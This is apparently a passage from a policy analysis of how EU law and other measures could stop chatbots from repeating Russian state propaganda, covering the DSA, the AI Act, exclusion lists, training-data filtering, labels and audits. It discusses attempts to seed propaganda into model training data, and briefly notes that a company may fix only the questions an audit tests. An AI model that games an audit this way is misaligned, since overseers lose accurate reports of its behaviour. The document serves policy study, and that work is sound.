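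From January, OpenAI will have to assess the risks that ChatGPT creates and take measures to reduce them. The risks include harm to elections and public security, and the spread of illegal content. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes material whose distribution breaks EU law, so OpenAI should probably consider banned Russian outlets in its assessment. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that the company must repeat the assessment every year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Independent auditors will check the work. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon.

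This approach could cover false claims that the sanctions don't. An invented story about a Ukrainian minister, for example, may be legal to repeat but still pose a risk to an election. OpenAI would have to show that it had examined the problem and responded reasonably, though it wouldn't have to keep every such story out of its answers.

It is still uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation rests on the search function, while many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search. They argue the rest of the chatbot could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. Even if it doesn't, they believe the duty to assess risks could extend to the choice of training data and to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. If they are right, the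 DSA might affect claims ChatGPT learned in training, on which the distribution ban has little effect.

The designation could also produce better evidence, because approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, subject to safeguards for confidentiality and trade secrets. They could ask for anonymous, aggregated figures on how often ChatGPT cites banned outlets or Pravda sites in the EU. Auditors have had to estimate this from questions they wrote themselves.

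ChatGPT was the first AI assistant to receive this designation, so Claude and Vibe did not have these duties when RSF published its test. Both could become subject to them if their search features pass the threshold, and Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has said that the Commission "will not hesitate" to designate more services. Grok is built into X, a social network that the Commission already supervises. The Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network.

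### Does the AI Act add anything?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has no rule against citing sanctioned media. It does require developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Burges Salmon warns that these duties do not exactly match those in the DSA, so OpenAI will have to work out where the two overlap.

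RSF's technology head wants the EU to classify chatbots that give access to RT and Sputnik as "high-risk" AI, according to Euronews' *RSF denuncia che ChatGPT, Claude, Grok e Gemini usano RT e Sputnik* (2026). The AI Act applies that category mainly to systems with particular purposes, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers. The category also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but a general chatbot that occasionally repeats propaganda isn't intended to do that. The duties for these high-risk uses do not apply yet.

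The summary of training data may be more useful. In its template, the Commission asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they collected content from, ranked by the amount taken from each. If rt.com or a Pravda address appeared there, researchers would know that the developer had collected a substantial amount of text from that site. They could conclude much less if the site were absent, because it could be in the other 90%, or its articles could have been collected from copies on other sites.

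## What could policy do beyond banning outlets?

EU sanctions name organisations, and regulators turn those names into lists of web addresses to block. A false claim can easily keep spreading after the organisation is sanctioned and its addresses are blocked. Doppelgänger, a campaign that imitates Western news sites, has run continuously since 2022 by replacing its web addresses, sometimes with misspelt versions of real newspapers' addresses, according to DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026).

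Blocking RT's website also doesn't stop its former staff from repeating its claims as guests on legal French channels. Xenia Fedorova, the former president of RT France, continued to spread Moscow's narratives in the French media, including CNews and Europe 1, after the EU suspended RT's broadcasts, according to the Council's reasons for sanctioning her in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions media figure for Russian manipulation in war narratives* (2026) reports the decision.

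A claim inside a trained model has no web address that a regulator could block, and DFRLab argues that only a full and very expensive retraining can remove it. That may be too pessimistic about what users see, since a developer who knows about a particular claim can also teach the model to reject it.

### Listing copy sites faster

With its April 2026 rule on mirror sites, the EU is trying to keep up with new addresses. The Commission's *Questions and Answers on the 20th package of sanctions against Russia* describes the rule as a "catch all" clause that covers accounts as well as websites. Regulators can now act against a copy without waiting for the Council to name it.

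Regulators could find many copies of banned sites with little effort. DFRLab notes that RT's mirrors share IP addresses with rt.com, so regulators could regularly check which other domains lead to the same servers. If internet providers automatically loaded a single EU list of these domains, each country would not have to repeat the search.

Even a list that is updated very quickly would miss successors that publish slightly different content. DFRLab's *How Sputnik Czechia’s successor adapted to circumvent sanctions* (2026) describes 42TČen, which published about 225 stories a month for most of 2023. It republished articles from Russian sites such as Rambler and topcor.ru under its own name. A site like this may not count as "substantially identical" to Sputnik, and it doesn't use Sputnik's branding. A regulator would then need to prove that it meets two of the other three criteria, such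 as shared management and shared technical infrastructure.

The Council of the European Union faced the same problem with cryptocurrency and responded more drastically. After it sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in February 2025, the exchange's business moved to other companies. The Council concluded that sanctioning more exchanges would probably just lead to new ones, and in April 2026 it banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia. The equivalent for media would be a ban on all Russian outlets, including those that have nothing to do with the war. That would be very hard to defend in court, because the RT France judgment relied on evidence about one company's owners and broadcasts.

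Faster listing also does little good if companies ignore the existing lists. Science Feedback's *Sanctioned but Thriving* (2024) found likely violations on large platforms, involving pages with over 3.8 million followers in total. Some sanctioned accounts appeared to earn money through the platforms' programmes, such as advertising on YouTube. Enforcing the existing lists is probably the cheaper improvement, since internet providers blocked fewer than a quarter of access attempts in ISD's test.

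Stricter enforcement also has a drawback, because it may lead companies to remove legal material. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* warn that companies can't escape the ban by invoking Article 15 of the e-commerce directive, which protects online services from a general duty to monitor their users. A company that fears prosecution may block a whole site, since checking each article costs more.

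### An exclusion list for live search

GDI proposes giving chatbots a regularly updated list of websites attributed to hostile states, so that they leave those sites out of their searches. This would be easy to implement, because the chatbot's software would check the address of each search result before passing the page to the model.

GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the list did not measurably change what Claude told the user. Ten answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. GDI calls the list a partial solution.

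The result is consistent with what NewsGuard saw in 2025, when chatbots that had stopped citing Pravda sites found the same claims elsewhere. Sadeghi calls blocking the network's domains a "whack-a-mole game" because new ones can appear the next day.

NewsGuard has tested a more ambitious system. Its *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) describes adding two of the company's products to commercially available models. The first, a set of reliability ratings for 35,000 publishers, kept unreliable sites out of the answers. The second is a constantly updated collection of refuted claims. If a question or answer matched one, the model received NewsGuard's refutation to use in its reply. On 30 prompts about Russian false claims, the system never repeated the claim, while the ten leading chatbots did so 20% of the time.

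The refutations may account for most of the effect, which would explain why GDI's list made so little difference on its own. This is uncertain because NewsGuard reported only the combined result. The test was also favourable, because NewsGuard had already researched the claims and could give the model the right answer. A rumour that started an hour ago would not be in the collection. NewsGuard sells both products, so an independent test on new rumours would be much more informative.

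An exclusion list can also remove useful evidence. Claude had read Sputnik and TASS when it answered GDI's question about the village of Volnoye, so it could explain that every report of the capture came from Russian state media. Without those pages, it might have said only that it found nothing, or relied on an unlisted blog that had copied the story. GDI says that citing a hostile state's site need not be a problem if the chatbot names the source and puts the claim in context.

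A better design might let the model read listed pages while telling it who controls them and that agreement among them isn't corroboration. This relies on the model's judgement, which varies a lot between models. Among answers that repeated a claim in GDI's test, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% and Mistral in 20%. Full exclusion may therefore make more sense for some products than for others.

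Whoever writes the list also gains power over what people see. Its effects are harder to notice than a blocked website, because readers can't tell which pages a chatbot skipped, and a publisher added by mistake might notice only a fall in visitors. Experts also disagree about who belongs on such a list. FDD counted Al Jazeera as state-aligned propaganda, and a list based on that judgement would remove one of the main sources that chatbots use on Gaza.

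GDI's list is less open to this objection than a general reliability rating because it is limited to sites attributed to hostile state actors. GDI could reduce the risk further by publishing the entries with reasons and letting an independent body hear appeals. Russian operators could then see which addresses to replace, but they can already find out by asking a chatbot.

### Filtering training data

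DFRLab recommends checking large public archives such as Common Crawl for propaganda and removing it before developers train on them. A single shared check would mainly benefit small developers and those that release their models for anyone to download, who tend to rely more on public archives and filter them less carefully.

Filtering training data by web address would miss copies on other sites, where most of the state wording in the *Nature* study of China turned up. In a DFRLab test, Meta's Llama 3.1 could reproduce, almost word for word, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. Removing CGTN's website from the training data might not have removed the copies distributed by press release services.

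Filters that compare the text itself can catch these copies, although translation and rewriting make this harder. Removing duplicates between Common Crawl's releases would be a good start, because nobody would have to decide which articles were propaganda.

Removing every known Kremlin claim would be less sensible, because a model needs to recognise a false story to refute it. Common Crawl would do better to publish a list of suspect pages than to delete them. Developers could then leave those pages out of training data, while researchers could still study them. DFRLab needed the archived copies to show that an RT article had probably reached Meta's training data.

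Nobody has shown that the Pravda network has influenced a model through training, so the best measures are cheap ones that would improve training data even if it hasn't.

### Labels on state-controlled sources

A chatbot could instead cite a state-controlled source and say who controls it. A note such as "Russian state news agency" next to a link would let readers see the source and help those who don't know what TASS is. It would be especially useful for TASS, which the EU hasn't banned. Labelling an RT article wouldn't make it legal to distribute in the EU.

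Developers probably shouldn't rely on the model to add the label, since some chatbots in RSF's tests failed to mention the sanctions even after reading about them. Software could instead label any answer that cites a listed address and put the label at the top, where readers are less likely to miss it.

Labels for state-controlled media fail when a claim reaches the chatbot through a site that appears independent. In the case of the Azerbaijani website that reprinted an RT article, the label would need to cover that article rather than the whole site. The invented call between Zelenskyy and the Belgian prime minister came from a local radio station's website, and it would have been wrong to label that site as state-controlled.

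People would also argue over the word "state", since France 24 has public funding too. A fair label would have to depend on editorial control, which takes more research to establish than funding. The audits examined chatbots' answers, not their effect on readers, so they can't show whether labels would change what anyone believes.

### Regular public audits

Greene and Shapiro want independent organisations to be able to test chatbots quickly and repeatedly, because propaganda, political events and the models themselves keep changing. Claude's record supports this. In May 2025 it gave false information in response to only 3 of NewsGuard's 45 prompts about Pravda claims, and cited no Pravda sites in those three answers. NewsGuard's 2026 audit describes worse performance, including an answer that treated a fabricated report in *Le Point* as real. A company or regulator relying on the 2025 result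 would have missed the change.

An automated audit can be reused for other subjects. Greene and Shapiro worked with the University of Pennsylvania to test how well models answered questions about voting in the 2026 US election, and found that every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. They are also working with Doublethink Lab to measure how often models repeated narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's election. The same method could cover Finnish or Latvian, which most audits of Russian propaganda have left out.

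Audits reduce propaganda only if companies respond to them, and a company can change only how its product handles the tested questions, as Microsoft seems to have done after NPR's test. Auditors can make this less useful by writing new questions for each round and publishing the old ones afterwards so that outsiders can check the work.

Greene and Shapiro believe such tools would cost a tiny fraction of what companies spend on AI. That is plausible for the software, though people would still have to check a sample of the automated scores in each language. The EU could use the results from January 2027, when OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT's risks under the Digital Services Act.

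### Hosting companies and domain registrars

When internet providers block a website, the site itself keeps running. To take it offline everywhere, a government can pressure the hosting company that supplies the servers, the registrar that sold the domain name, or the registry that manages all names with a given ending, such as .com.

The EU tried this with the hosting company Stark Industries in 2025. Its owners, the Neculiti brothers, reportedly learned of the sanctions from the press about 12 days in advance. KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) describes how they moved much of the business to a new Moldovan company, which investigators connected to them through a reused phone number. Recorded Future (2025) found that such companies can quickly change their names and give clients new internet addresses. Those clients include influence operations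 as well as criminals.

Aeza, a Russian hosting company that researchers have linked to Doppelgänger, also rebranded after sanctions. The United States and its partners then sanctioned its director and two front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, according to Cybersecurity Help's *The US and partners sanction Russian bulletproof hosting firms*. Aeza had operated servers in Europe, but European authorities had not acted against it when VSquare reported on the company. Aeza rejected the allegations and said it followed the law.

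Sanctions on hosting companies would work better if the leaks stopped and several countries acted on the same day. They would still only slow an operator down, but each move costs money and breaks links to the old site.

Action at the registry can do far more damage. In July 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a VPN provider whose listed web addresses included its Telegram channel, t.me/FirstVPNService. The registry operator, Identity Digital, said it had blocked t.me at the request of the Treasury's sanctions office. Telegram owns that domain, so every t.me link worldwide stopped working. Meduza's *U.S. Treasury sanctions on a VPN service knocked out Telegram’s short-link domain* (2026) reports that the links were working again later that day and cites a tech outlet's view that the block was probably a mistake.

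The same accident is less likely with the Pravda network, which controls its own domains. Suspending news-pravda.com would disable all the national sites built on it without affecting anyone else's sites. But an American company runs the .com registry, and the United States has no ban on RT like the EU's. The network could also move to a domain ending whose registry ignores European requests.

### More reliable pages in smaller languages

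Removing a false story doesn't give a chatbot reliable information to use instead. If *LLMs grooming or data voids?* is right that most citations of Kremlin sites reflect gaps in reliable information, governments should also pay to fill those gaps.

Many refutations already exist in English, and translating one into Finnish or Gaelic costs much less than a new investigation. It helps if the page contains the exact names in the rumour, since people type those names. Denmark's military denied the Jepp Hansen story in an email to NewsGuard, but a chatbot could find such a denial much more easily on a public web page in several languages.

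Fact-checkers can't match the volume of the Pravda network, which NewsGuard estimates publishes about 18,000 articles for each of its false claims. But one clear refutation on a trusted site may be enough, because search engines don't simply count pages. Speed is a harder problem, because fact-checkers can only refute a story after it appears.

Ukraine banned RT in 2014 and the Russian social network VK in 2017, while producing a great deal of its own content. Civil society groups there publish "white lists" of reliable media. DFRLab credits this combination with limiting the visibility of Kremlin media inside Ukraine, although it can't show how much each part contributed. Ukraine has much less influence over what people in other countries read about it. A Ukrainian government centre claims that 63% of the content about Ukraine produced abroad comes from Russian information channels, a surprisingly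 high figure that must depend heavily on what the centre counted.

Public money for journalism can threaten its independence, and a government-funded fact-check may look like propaganda to the people who most need persuading. Having an independent fund choose the recipients would reduce these problems but not remove them.

Licensing is another way to give chatbots better sources. If AI companies paid the newspapers that now block their crawlers, chatbots could draw on their articles as well as on the propaganda. But the companies might buy mainly from large publishers in English, French and German, where reliable reporting is already plentiful. Small publishers would probably do better by negotiating together, and a public subsidy could pay for licences in languages with too few users to interest an AI company.

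### Objections about censorship

Gript, an Irish news site, reported the mirror rule as a tightening of "online censorship". That concern is fair even for people who dislike RT. The General Court's judgment on RT France covered only that company, and each extension to a copy, a sympathetic website or a commentator needs its own justification. Fedorova's case is particularly awkward because the Council's reasons include things she said in legal French media. The Council can reply that it also sanctioned her for her part in running a state propaganda outlet, and she can challenge the decision in court.

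European bans also give Moscow an excuse to block European media. After the EU banned eight more Russian outlets in February 2025, Russia announced that it was blocking 15 European ones. The Russian foreign ministry called this a "reciprocal response" and did not name the outlets, according to Ukrinform's *Russia blocks 15 European media outlets in response to EU sanctions*.

But Russia doesn't need an excuse to restrict media. In December 2025 a Russian registrar disabled moscowtimes.ru after a complaint from the state communications regulator, without giving a reason. The Moscow Times' *Roskomnadzor Seizes Domains Including Moscowtimes.ru Without Court Order* (2025) reports that the regulator had begun seizing domains before parliament approved a proposed law on such seizures. RT France, by contrast, was given published reasons for its ban and a hearing before fifteen judges.

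The EU can rely on that contrast only as long as it keeps those safeguards. It could easily lose them if officials privately pressed AI companies to adopt a secret exclusion list. Publishers would then have no decision to challenge in court.

### Do warnings help the propagandists?

The Social Design Agency apparently counted refutations of its stories as results. A headline that Russia has "infected" Western AI could likewise help a contractor win more money for work that has achieved little. Exaggerated warnings may also lead people to distrust accurate answers from AI models. Greene and Shapiro argue that policy shouldn't depend on "scary anecdotes drawn from opaquely selected questions".

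Saying nothing has risks as well, because companies can't correct chatbots' false answers if nobody tells them. Some chatbots stopped citing Pravda sites within months of NewsGuard's first audit of the network, and the publicity is a likely reason. Sadeghi also reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbots' answers to make their own claims look more credible.

Researchers can publish a warning without advertising the operation by reporting how often chatbots fail on ordinary questions as well as the hardest ones, and by not repeating a contractor's own claims about its reach.

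### What governments and companies have adopted

By late 2026, the EU had shifted some of its attention from outlets to the people and organisations behind them. In April it listed Euromore, which the EEAS called an "unofficial media relay". In November it sanctioned 30 people and two organisations, including the Social Design Agency, 24 people working for it, and Chay Bowes, who is associated with RT International. *EU sanctions Russian propaganda network and pro-Kremlin hackers over hybrid attacks* (Oren, 2026) describes this as an attempt to reach the structures behind the propaganda as well as its public distribution. *The EU extends sanctions to nearly all major Russian banks* (EEAS, 2026) refers to the EU's "largest-ever sanctions action" against information manipulation networks.

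These listings avoid the problem of changing domains, because a person can't be replaced as easily as a web address. They may make it harder for the agency to hire Europeans or rent servers in the EU. They are less of a threat to staff who live in Moscow and are paid by the Russian state, and they don't remove pages that chatbots can already find.

None of these measures gives AI companies a common list of pages to exclude or label. The companies have made their own choices, and only Meta AI kept refusing RSF's requests for banned outlets. Greene and Shapiro found that some models still cite the Pravda network, though they cite reliable news sources much more often.
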